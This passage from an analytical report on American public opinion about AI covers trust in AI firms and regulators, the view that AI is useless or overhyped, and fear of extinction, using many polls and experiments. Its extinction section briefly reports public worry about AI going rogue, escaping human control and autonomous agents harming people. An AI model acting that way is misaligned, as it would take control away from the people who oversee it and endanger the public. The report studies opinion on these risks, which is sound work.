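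Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who are far better known than most of the others, drew 69% and 70% distrust. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company, Alphabet, drew about 75%. Some young people probably answered "don't trust" for a name they didn't recognize, though they may think worse of Amodei than of Musk. Nadella's result shows that fame can't be the only factor.

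Anthropic has a good reputation among people who say they are familiar with it. It ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations (Axios, 2026). The pollsters first asked 6,226 people to name the companies with the best and worst reputations, then took the 100 named most often. In a second survey, 18,523 people each rated three companies, chosen from those they said they were very or somewhat familiar with (Axios, 2026). Anthropic made the list for the first time in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026).

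Both results can be right. Suppose 30% of young adults have heard of Amodei, 70% of those trust him, and everyone else answers "don't trust". Most people who had heard of him would trust him, but 79% of the whole sample would be counted as distrusting him.

The ranking also shows that party now affects how people see some AI companies. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points. The gap was 1 point for Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Republicans and Democrats mostly agree, however, that the rich will gain from AI.

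### What distrust predicts

Two 2025 papers used regression to test whether trust is associated with other attitudes to AI. Regression estimates how much answers differ between people who differ in one trait, such as trust in companies, but are alike in the others analyzed.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in AI companies with three questions in a survey of 1,099 American adults, recruited from online panels between May and July 2023. People were asked how much they trusted the companies, whether they trusted the creators of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. The second question is about motives and the third about competence. The three had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76, which implies an average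 correlation of about 0.5, so doubts about motives and doubts about competence tend to go together but are not the same.

Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government, trust in AI technologies and perceived risk separately. To measure perceived risk, they averaged people's agreement that AI was likely to cause human extinction and that it might harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. They then used these measures to predict support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. The figures below are adjusted for age, sex, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI.

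| Predictor | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI | Slowing AI, with perceived risk included | Banning advanced AI, with perceived risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | | +0.49 | +0.59 |

A person one standard deviation more trusting of AI companies than another, but otherwise alike, scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on support for slowing AI, a moderate effect of about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. Distrust of the companies predicted support for bans much less strongly than distrust of the technology did. This fits Walt, who wants the owners controlled but doesn't want to abolish what they own.

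When the analysis includes perceived risk, the effect of company trust on support for slowing AI halves, and its effect on support for bans disappears. Bullock and colleagues suggest that company trust may matter mainly by changing how risky people think AI is. Fear of AI could also make people distrust the companies building it, and a single survey can't show which comes first. Trust in companies and perceived risk correlated at −0.39, so people who distrusted companies tended to see AI as riskier, but many people had one attitude without the other.

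The second paper, by Palm and colleagues, used their May 2024 survey, which didn't measure trust in AI companies directly. One of its two closest questions was whether science overcomes almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones, which Palm and colleagues call trust in science. The other was whether Silicon Valley's innovators should have the freedom to innovate while planning for side effects. Each extra point of trust in science, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.17 points less concern about AI and 0.22 points more support for developing it. Each extra point of support for Silicon Valley's freedom went with 0.17 points less concern and 0.38 points more support for developing AI.

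Someone who strongly agreed with giving Silicon Valley freedom would be about 1 point less concerned than someone who strongly disagreed, and 2.3 points more supportive of developing AI. A third question gave nearly the reverse pattern. People who strongly agreed that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI were about 1.3 points more concerned than those who strongly disagreed, but only 0.4 points less supportive of development. Caution seems to make people worry, while reluctance to give Silicon Valley freedom is more closely associated with opposition to developing AI.

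That contrast may partly come from the wording, since wanting to give innovators freedom to progress is close to supporting development. A libertarian could also distrust the executives and still oppose regulating them. Palm and colleagues cite a more direct result from a 2024 study by David, Choung and Seberger, in which people who trusted technology corporations more also preferred to let them regulate themselves.

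Both datasets are old for this subject. A person's politics had no clear effect on support for slowing AI in 2023, and party had no clear effect on concern about AI in 2024. Since then, Democrats have become more worried than Republicans, and confidence in large technology companies has dropped. The effects found in these datasets probably still run in the same direction, but their sizes may have changed.

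In Anthropic's more recent survey, the 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted every institution more, including AI companies, and were much less inclined to want development slowed or stopped. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public. More trusting people may oppose a slowdown without opposing regulation.

### When people distrust the regulators too

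People who distrust AI companies often also distrust the government that could regulate them. In Bullock and colleagues' data, trust in companies correlated with trust in government at 0.50, or at 0.68 using only the question that mentioned trusting governments. Some of this correlation may come from people who give similar scores to everything on a list. If half the public trusted the companies, half trusted the government, and the correlation were 0.50, 37.5% would distrust both and 12.5% would distrust only the companies.

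This overlap makes one of the regression results easy to misread. The +0.23 in the table seems to mean that people who trust the government want AI slowed. In the raw data they don't, because trust in government and support for slowing AI correlated at −0.05, which is practically nothing. The positive figure appears only when the analysis compares people who trust the companies equally. With just those two kinds of trust in the analysis, the coefficient for government is

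$$\beta_G = \frac{r_{GS} - r_{GC}\,r_{CS}}{1 - r_{GC}^2} = \frac{-0.05 - (0.50)(-0.41)}{1 - 0.50^2} = +0.21$$

where $G$ is trust in government, $C$ is trust in companies and $S$ is support for slowing AI. Most people who trust the government also trust the companies, and their trust in the companies pulls their support down by about as much as their trust in the government pushes it up. The strongest support for a slowdown should come from people who trust the government and distrust the companies, and there aren't many of them.

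People doubt the government's willingness to act more than its power. On seven-point scales, Bullock and colleagues' respondents rated their trust in governments at 3.09 on average, but governments' power to enforce AI rules effectively at 4.79. The Californians in the focus groups distrusted the government because they thought the industry would gain control of whoever was supposed to regulate it. One feared that corporate lobbyists would control any commission the state set up, and another asked of legislators, "Are their campaigns funded by these companies?" They wanted to ban lawmakers from owning shares in companies affected by AI.

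In a CBS News poll, two-thirds of Americans said government policy would probably or certainly not ensure the appropriate use of AI. Yet in Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted government involvement, while 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI. At least 51% therefore wanted the government involved without trusting the federal government to make those decisions. This may partly explain the appeal of independent experts and of letting courts make companies pay for harm, because neither requires much trust in politicians.

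Trust in the regulator also depends on who is in office. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (October 2026) found that a majority disapproved of the president's handling of AI. Slightly more people trusted Democrats than Republicans on the issue, but many trusted neither party or weren't sure. Californians were 9 points more likely to trust their state government than the federal government to control AI. In June, Gallup found that Republicans' confidence in the presidency was 70 points higher than Democrats'. If the president's appointees ran a federal AI regulator, it would probably gain one party's trust and lose the other's whenever a different party won the White House.

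## The belief that AI is useless or overrated

A worker could completely trust the company that built her office's chatbot and still want it gone because it can't do the invoices. People who call AI useless mean different things. Some mean that its answers are unreliable. Others mean that it is overrated, that they personally have no need for it, or that they wouldn't want what it produces even if it did the job well. Someone can hold any of these views without the others, and pollsters seldom ask about more than one at a time.

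### Unreliable answers

Most Americans know that AI can get things wrong. In the October 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, 74% agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53% said it had given them a wrong answer that sounded real, an error researchers call a hallucination.

People can know that AI hallucinates without thinking it useless. In the same survey, 49% agreed that generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes pictures, can produce reliable content, and 26% disagreed. At least 23% must therefore think both that AI can be reliable and that its confident answers may be wrong. Respondents were much more doubtful about AI working alone. Only 22% agreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision, and 53% disagreed.

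The share of people who appear to distrust AI depends heavily on the answer choices. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 76% trusted AI's information "only some of the time" (49%) or "hardly ever" (27%). About a week later, YouGov found that 45% had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information, while 47% had a fair amount or a great deal. Someone who uses AI every day and checks its answers might well choose "only some of the time". In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about.

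Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on 10,890 online interviews from April to August 2025, includes a question closer to Denise's own view. Half of respondents did not trust AI to be helpful, and 33% did. Some of those who did not trust it may have been thinking about whom AI helps, as Walt would, rather than whether it works.

### Overhyped or overpriced

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, more adults thought that what they had heard and read about AI understated its importance than overstated it. Kennedy and colleagues report that 21% of adults thought AI had been made "a bigger deal than it really is", 36% thought it had been made a smaller deal, and 36% thought people had described it about right. Most of the rest had heard nothing about AI and were not asked.

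Men were more likely than women to call AI overblown (26% to 17%), but the share was 21% among both Republicans and Democrats. In the March Quinnipiac poll, only 8% said AI was developing more slowly than they had expected, while 51% said it was developing faster.

Believing that AI is a financial bubble is different from believing that it is useless. The closest survey question about a bubble seems to be one that YouGov asked in February 2026, when 54% of Americans said companies were investing too much in AI, 22% said the right amount and 4% too little. Respondents could say "too much" without thinking AI overrated. Even someone who expects a crash may think highly of the technology, as The AI Daily Brief's *The Rise of the Anti-AI Movement* (2026) points out. For example, British investors who lost their savings on railway shares in the 1840s had overpaid for a technology that worked.

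### No use for it

In February 2026, 51% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they never use chatbots. Pew asked these 2,502 people how much each of five reasons explained why.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concerned about how personal information will be used | 54% | 24% | 20% |
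| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

Lack of interest was the top reason for not using chatbots, and the non-users who called it a major reason make up about 31% of all adults. That is the largest group of people with no use for AI in any of these polls, but many of them may have no opinion about how well it works. Some, such as retired people, may think it works well and still not want it. About three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots.

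Among chatbot users, 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. This doesn't show that non-users are mistaken, since people who tried a chatbot and found it unhelpful have probably stopped using it.

### Unwelcome even when it works

A person can also reject AI's output without finding any fault in it. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people to imagine that they liked something and later found out that AI had made it. 49% said they would like a painting less, and 38% a song. If a helpful online customer service agent turned out to be a chatbot, 41% said they would feel worse about the experience.

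These people would be judging the maker, because the painting would look the same. Some might feel tricked, some might be thinking of artists who lost work, and some might share Ruth's refusal on principle. Most people asked about the song and customer service examples, and 48% of those asked about the painting, said their view wouldn't change.

Fewer people refuse AI outright when the stakes are practical. Quinnipiac asked in March what people would prefer if AI were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 14% would rely on the human alone and 3% on AI alone, while 81% wanted both.

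More people reject AI at work. In the Anthropic survey, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs, even for the tasks at which they rated AI most capable, such as research and data analysis. But 75% said AI was at least as good as people at research, so at least a fifth of Americans must believe this and still want no AI in their own work.

### What people think AI can do

In late 2025, Anthropic's survey asked about 14 workplace tasks. The share of respondents rating AI as good as people or better was highest for research and lowest for service and support, at 44%. These shares include everyone who chose the middle of a five-point scale.

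YouGov's spring 2026 poll asked people to compare AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, both now and in ten years. Each respondent saw a random 15 of them. The table shows seven kinds of work and leaves out respondents who said they weren't sure.

| Kind of work | At least equal now | Worse now | At least equal in ten years | Worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 19% | 64% | 20% |
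| Creating software | 54% | 24% | 55% | 23% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 39% | 47% | 33% |
| Providing customer service | 38% | 48% | 41% | 43% |
| Writing novels | 33% | 51% | 38% | 45% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 54% | 42% | 41% |
| Conducting therapy | 24% | 55% | 28% | 50% |

The public's opinion of AI depends on the task and on whom AI is compared with. That comparison probably explains much of the gap between the two surveys on research, because Anthropic asked about research as an office task and YouGov asked about scientific research by professionals.

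People expect AI to be hardly better at any of this work in ten years than it is now, except for driving. These forecasts are more surprising, since many people say AI is developing faster than they expected.

People who call AI useless are wrong if they mean that it can't do useful work. Axios' *The three realities of AI* describes heavy users who run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) around the clock, and cites an Anthropic report that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. It also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy saying that many people let one session with the free version of ChatGPT define their view. People who say that AI makes mistakes are still right, and Denise may be right about her own chatbot, which could be far worse than the best models.

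### How useless AI could still be dangerous

It seems natural that people who think AI is useless should be less afraid of harms that depend on it being very capable. A program that can't process an invoice is not going to defeat an army, and an employer who tries to replace a clerk with it will soon need to hire a clerk again.

But some harms require only that people rely on AI. A hospital might use it to read scans, or a government to decide who gets benefits, and it might do the job badly. The damage depends on how often people use the system as well as how often it is wrong. Suppose one program gets 10% of its decisions wrong and handles 1,000 cases a year, while a better one gets 1% wrong and handles a million. The first makes 100 mistakes a year and the second makes 10,000. Someone can therefore fear this kind of harm while thinking AI is no good, as long as they believe someone in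 charge thinks otherwise.

Someone can also doubt today's AI and fear what it may become. One respondent told Civiqs that AI was "not sufficiently developed to be a problem" but might become autonomous in 10 to 15 years.

Whether AI is capable and whether it is dangerous are therefore separate questions, and there are people who give each combination of answers.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is not dangerous |
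|---|---|---|
| **AI is capable** | Owen, who fears AI because it works so well | Enthusiasts who use it all day and expect it to go well |
| **AI is not capable** | People who expect hospitals, employers or governments to rely on bad AI | Denise, who finds it a nuisance and a waste of money |

Ruth could be in any of the four groups, since her objection doesn't depend on how she answers either question. Commentators tend to overlook the bottom-left group. Axios divides people into "power users", "resisters" who understand AI and want no part of it, and "doubters" who see glitchy chatbots. The AI Daily Brief separates "capability skeptics" from safety campaigners, who agree with AI's boosters about how powerful it is. Neither distinguishes doubters who are afraid of AI from those who aren't.

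Yet when people explain why they think AI is unsafe, they mention mistakes most often. Civiqs asked respondents to explain in their own words and used AI to help sort 4,565 replies by main concern. About 21% mentioned misinformation, mistakes and false output, and 8% mentioned AI becoming autonomous. Many people in the larger group would fit the bottom left of the table, although some were worried about other people spreading falsehoods.

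### Do doubters worry less?

No pollster seems to have published a table showing how fear of AI varies with belief in its abilities, or with the belief that it is overhyped or in a bubble, but several results come close.

In Pew's June 2025 survey, 25% rated AI's benefits for society high, 57% rated its risks high and 15% rated both high. It follows that 42% rated only the risks high, 10% rated only the benefits high and 33% rated neither high.

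| | Rated risks high | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rated benefits high** | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| **Did not** | 42% | 33% | 75% |

Of the people who saw high benefits, 15 in 25, or 60%, also saw high risks, compared with 42 in 75, or 56%, of everyone else. The correlation is about 0.04, so expecting great benefits from AI is almost unrelated to seeing great risks. The result could be slightly different among people with firm opinions, because those who were unsure about both are counted as seeing neither high benefits nor high risks. At most 11% of adults were unsure about both, and removing that many would make the correlation about −0.05, still close to zero.

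However, people can think AI is very able and still rate its benefits low. Owen thinks AI is extremely able and might give it a low rating. Also, 41% of adults rated the benefits "medium", so most people in the bottom row don't think AI is useless.

YouGov's spring poll is firmer evidence that people can both doubt AI and worry about it, at least about the economy. In it, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs and 46% expected it to lower workers' average productivity or leave it unchanged, so at least 10% must have expected both. Holding both views makes sense if these people expect employers to buy AI even without a productivity gain. Similarly, at least 17% in YouGov's February poll thought both that companies were investing too much in AI and that it would reduce jobs.

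Those are minimums, and they don't show whether doubters are more or less worried than other people. To find that out, we can compare groups in the March Quinnipiac poll.

| Group | Trust AI's information "hardly ever" | "Very concerned" about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 29% | 28% |
| Democrats | 28% | 49% |
| Men | 27% | 32% |
| Women | 27% | 44% |
| People with a four-year degree | 19% | 39% |
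| People without one | 32% | 38% |
| Say they know a great deal about AI | 25% | 50% |
| Say they know hardly anything | 44% | 31% |

Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about AI, and women more likely than men, but distrust of AI's answers is equally common in both parties and both sexes. People without degrees distrust the answers more than people with degrees but are no more concerned. Something other than doubt about accuracy must explain the gaps in concern by party and sex. Only the last two rows suggest a link between distrust and concern, and there the people who distrust AI's answers most are the least likely to be very concerned. These are group averages, though, and can hide links between individuals.

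Changes over time also suggest, as most of these comparisons do, that worry about AI doesn't depend mainly on how able people think it is. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI did worse than people fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Yet the share who thought AI did more harm than good was almost the same in both years, at 40% and 39%. That share fell and then jumped back in between, so other causes may have masked an effect of perceived ability.

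Overall, the evidence suggests that doubting AI's abilities and worrying about AI are only weakly related. This is also the most likely reading of the driving question that Rafe and colleagues analyzed. The evidence doesn't support the idea that people who think AI performs poorly are generally calm about it.

### People who use AI and people who don't

In Anthropic's survey, 70% of people who never used AI worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. The figures were 62% and 46% for the worry that AI will leave people unable to think for themselves. Kennedy and colleagues report that 62% of the people who interacted with AI least often were more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of those who did so several times a day. In the Civiqs survey, 55% of people who didn't use AI in their personal lives called it a bad thing, compared with 12% of daily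 users.

It is tempting to conclude that people who think AI is useless are the most afraid of it. But not using AI is different from thinking it useless. Suppose that 45% of Anthropic's non-users distrusted AI's accuracy, the share of Pew's non-users who called that a major reason. If those doubters worried about job loss at a rate $x$ and the other non-users at a rate $y$, then

$$0.45x + 0.55y = 0.70$$

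Anthropic's 70% is consistent with anywhere from 33% of the doubters being worried, which would make them much calmer than the average American, to all of them being worried. The low end assumes that all the other non-users were worried, and the high end assumes that 45% of them were.

The direction of causation is also unclear. Anthropic suggests that using AI may give people skills that make them feel safer, or show them its limits, but warns that its heaviest users are early adopters who already had a different outlook. Worry could also keep people away from AI. People who use AI more are not always less worried. Postgraduates use it more than people who stopped at high school, and they are nearly 10 points more worried about job loss. Adults under 30 use it more than older adults and, as Pew found in February 2026, are more likely to expect it to harm society.

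### Two questions for the same people

A pollster could measure the overlap directly by asking two questions and publishing the cross-tabulation. One would be about ability, such as "Does today's AI do most office work better than a trained person, about as well, or worse?" The other would be about danger, such as "Over the next ten years, is AI likely or unlikely to cause serious harm to large numbers of people?" Both should offer "don't know", and neither should ask people whether they agree with a statement, because some people tend to agree regardless of what it says. Asking the first question again about AI ten years from now would identify those who think it useless today but expect it to become powerful.

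Pew Research Center's June 2025 survey asked the same 4,831 people whether AI had been made too big a deal and how risky it was for society, but Pew reports the two results separately. From those results alone, the share of people who thought AI overblown and also rated its risks high could be anything from 0% to 100% of that group. A researcher with the individual answers could calculate the actual share. The sample included roughly 1,060 people who thought AI overblown, enough to detect a difference of about 3 or 4 percentage points between them and everyone else, before allowing for weighting.

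## Fear of catastrophe

A person can use AI every day and still fear that it could kill everyone. In polls from 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans with some version of that fear ranged from about 10% to 84%. Opinion changed a little over those two years, but most of the range comes from differences in the questions.

### One fear, seven questions

In September 2026, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The same month, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% answered "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", or 63% in all. In the spring, 45% of YouGov respondents had been concerned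 about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth".

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the highest figure. In the institute's June survey of likely voters, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone deals with it. The lowest figure for a direct question is 16%, the share who picked AI when YouGov asked for up to three likely causes of human extinction.

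| What people had to do | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that loss of control is a serious risk that Congress should see to | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 84% |
| Say they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| Call the risk of AI destroying humanity at least moderate | Public First, September 2026 | 63% |
| Say they were concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45% |
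| Say that AI is likely to drive humanity extinct | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Pick AI as one of up to three likely causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| Bring up control of AI as their main reason for thinking it risky | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | about 10% |

The Pew figure is an estimate, calculated as 17% of the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks high, and not all of the replies in that 17% were about catastrophe.

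AIPI's statement makes two claims at once and gives respondents nothing to weigh against them. Someone who wants Congress to monitor AI, but has no idea whether it could escape control, would probably agree. The agree-or-disagree format may also have raised the figure. For most of its questions on oversight, AIPI asked people to choose between two approaches or say whether they supported a proposal, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. It also asked people to agree or disagree with three statements about control, and at least 82% agreed with each. Those statements covered different subjects from the other questions, so some of the difference may be real, but acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, probably accounts for part of it.

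Quinnipiac and YouGov both asked how concerned people were, but their results differ by 28 points. This is partly because 18% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Among people with an opinion, the figures are 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, a gap of about 20 points. The wording probably explains much of the rest. AI could threaten human survival without ending it, so more people can say yes to Quinnipiac's question. Quinnipiac also polled after a summer of warnings about rogue AI agents.

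"Concerned" is ambiguous. One reader who replied to an online post, *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, pointed out that people may be "very concerned" about extinction because they think it probable, or because it would be terrible. Another YouGov result suggests that people aren't only judging probability. In March 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and a few weeks later 45% were concerned that AI would. Technology includes AI as well as other threats such as nuclear weapons, so if people were judging only probability, we would expect a much larger share to be concerned about technology than about AI. The 4-point difference could be chance, but there is no sign of a large gap in the other direction.

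Asking directly about probability can miss people who take the risk seriously. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone could call the risk "significant", given what is at stake, and still say no when another pollster asks whether extinction is likely. The median machine learning researcher gave the same 5% estimate for an outcome such as extinction in a survey cited in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The findings that 63% see at least a moderate risk and 27% think extinction likely could therefore both be accurate.

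YouGov let people choose up to three disasters from a list that included AI. AI ranked behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). The three-choice limit explains only part of AI's low share. The percentages add up to 208%, and 10% of people said they didn't know, so the other 90% made about 2.3 choices each. At least a third of them must have had a choice left that they could have given to AI.

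### Change since 2023

YouGov has repeated its question about concern that AI will end the human race, which makes it possible to see a trend. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. According to YouGov (2025), the share was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. By spring 2026 it was 45%, nearly the same as three years earlier.

Liberals have become more worried about AI ending humanity, while conservatives' concern has barely changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. The gap was smaller in Public First's poll that month, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

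The party order was reversed on YouGov's list of causes of extinction. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, though the gap could be chance. Much of the increase among liberals may have come later. On the same list, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans picked climate change, which left Democrats with fewer choices for other causes. A Democrat can therefore be more worried about AI than a Republican and still rank it lower.

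Comparing answers to different questions can suggest a trend where there is none. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of American voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll that July. Compared with the 46% from April, this looks like a 24-point increase in three months, but most of the gap is probably there because the April question measured concern and the July question measured approval of precautions. Comparing YouGov's 46% from 2023 with Quinnipiac's 73% from 2026 is the same mistake.

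The population matters too. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024.

### People misusing AI, or AI acting alone

Someone who fears a catastrophe may be imagining a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, or an AI system that nobody can stop. Quinnipiac asked in September which concerned people more, and 52% said people using AI to harm humanity, 33% said autonomous AI agents doing harm, 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion.

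In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival. Even if that group includes everyone who chose autonomous agents as the greater worry, it also includes 40% of Americans who did not. They make up more than half of the 73%, and many of them must be thinking of what other people will do with the technology.

A forced choice also doesn't show how many people worry about both misuse and AI acting on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although only a third of Quinnipiac's respondents put that ahead of misuse.

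Surveys with longer lists of harms also find more concern about misuse than about AI acting on its own. In late 2025, respondents to Anthropic's survey flagged criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Anthropic reports that each harm on the list worried at least a quarter of Americans, and that only three worried a majority: job loss, dependence on AI and misinformation. So between 25% and 50% must have worried about AI going rogue.

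The survey by Clearer Thinking shows a similar order. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that the top three of 16 worries in October 2025 were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all things that people do with AI. Autonomous weapons came sixth, handing more and more control to AI came seventh, and superintelligence came 13th.

That rank understates people's concern about superintelligence. Average concern was above 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "somewhat concerned". The top three worries ranked clearly above the bottom 12, but the order of those in the middle was much less certain. Participants read that superintelligence was a "hypothetical scenario" that could "potentially" harm humanity, while misinformation was defined as something that already happens. Half of them also read a warning that an out-of-control superintelligence could end all life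 on Earth, though the study's longer descriptions barely raised concern overall.

"Misuse" can mean much smaller things than catastrophe. In a YouGov survey where an AI interviewer asked people in Britain for their views in their own words, 32% mentioned misuse and online harms, a category made up of fraud, scams, deepfakes and abusive content. Quinnipiac's phrase, "harm to humanity", suggests something bigger, but a respondent thinking of a scammer might choose it as readily as one thinking of a biological weapon. Quinnipiac's 52% therefore includes an unknown number of people who don't fear a catastrophe.

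### Does this fear crowd out others?

Critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. People who worry about one harm tend to worry about the others, but a frightening story might still shift their attention. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, call the critics' claim the distraction hypothesis and tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants.

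The researchers took real news headlines and the opening lines of the stories, then had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times so that they differed only in content. Each participant saw either five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or no headlines. Participants then rated statements about all three kinds of outcome, judging how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how big its impact would be if it happened.

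They ran the experiments in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and in June with 4,800 Americans. The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed people's ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

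| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
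| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, although only the February increase was clearly more than chance. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

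The exception came in May, when people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This is the only result in the table that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The June experiment tested this again with more people, who rated every statement instead of one from each category, and found a small increase. The range calculated from its published p-value runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, but a slight one is possible.

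The word "concerned" is ambiguous because it can refer to how likely a harm is or how large its impact would be. Participants thought existential harm less likely than immediate harm, and thought AI less capable of causing it, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone who answers a question about concern by thinking of impact will therefore seem more worried about extinction than someone who thinks of likelihood, even if they agree about both. Hoes and Gilardi also found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate factors, so the two are distinct worries even if the same people often have both.

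Because the experiments randomly assigned what participants read, they can show whether headlines changed people's answers, which an ordinary poll can't. But the participants were paid volunteers who saw five headlines once and answered soon afterwards. Years of news coverage might have a different effect, and so might a single warning from someone people trust. The comparison group read nothing, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of reading about AI.

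A more basic limit is that rating scales don't force people to choose. A participant can give both extinction and bias the highest score, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, and critics often worry about competition for these. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction draws funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Surveys of the public can't settle that question, so researchers would have to look at budgets, hearings and laws.

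### Concern without priority

Few people who fear an AI catastrophe treat AI as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, about 7% of voters who thought extinction likely named AI as one of their top two issues, barely more than the share among other voters.

The question let voters name only two issues, so someone who ranked AI third, behind prices and health care, would look the same as someone who never thought about it. The extinction question also doesn't seem to have set a time limit, and a person who expects extinction in 300 years has little reason to base their vote on it in November.

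Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, has another explanation. He thinks AI's dangers remain theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly. He compares this to Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court ruling that protected the right to abortion. Overturning it was always unpopular, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the court did it in 2022. The magazine's poll offers some support, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers have already had the most exposure to AI.

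This explanation fits job loss better than extinction, because no voters would be left to react to an extinction. A smaller disaster would have to change their minds first. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI won't become a major issue without a crisis.

Some people may also give the danger little weight because they doubt the people warning about it. Denise thinks talk of extinction is advertising, and 26% of Americans told Public First that AI leaders' warnings were marketing meant to make their products seem powerful. But about half thought the leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, so doubts about sincerity can't fully explain why people give the danger such low priority.

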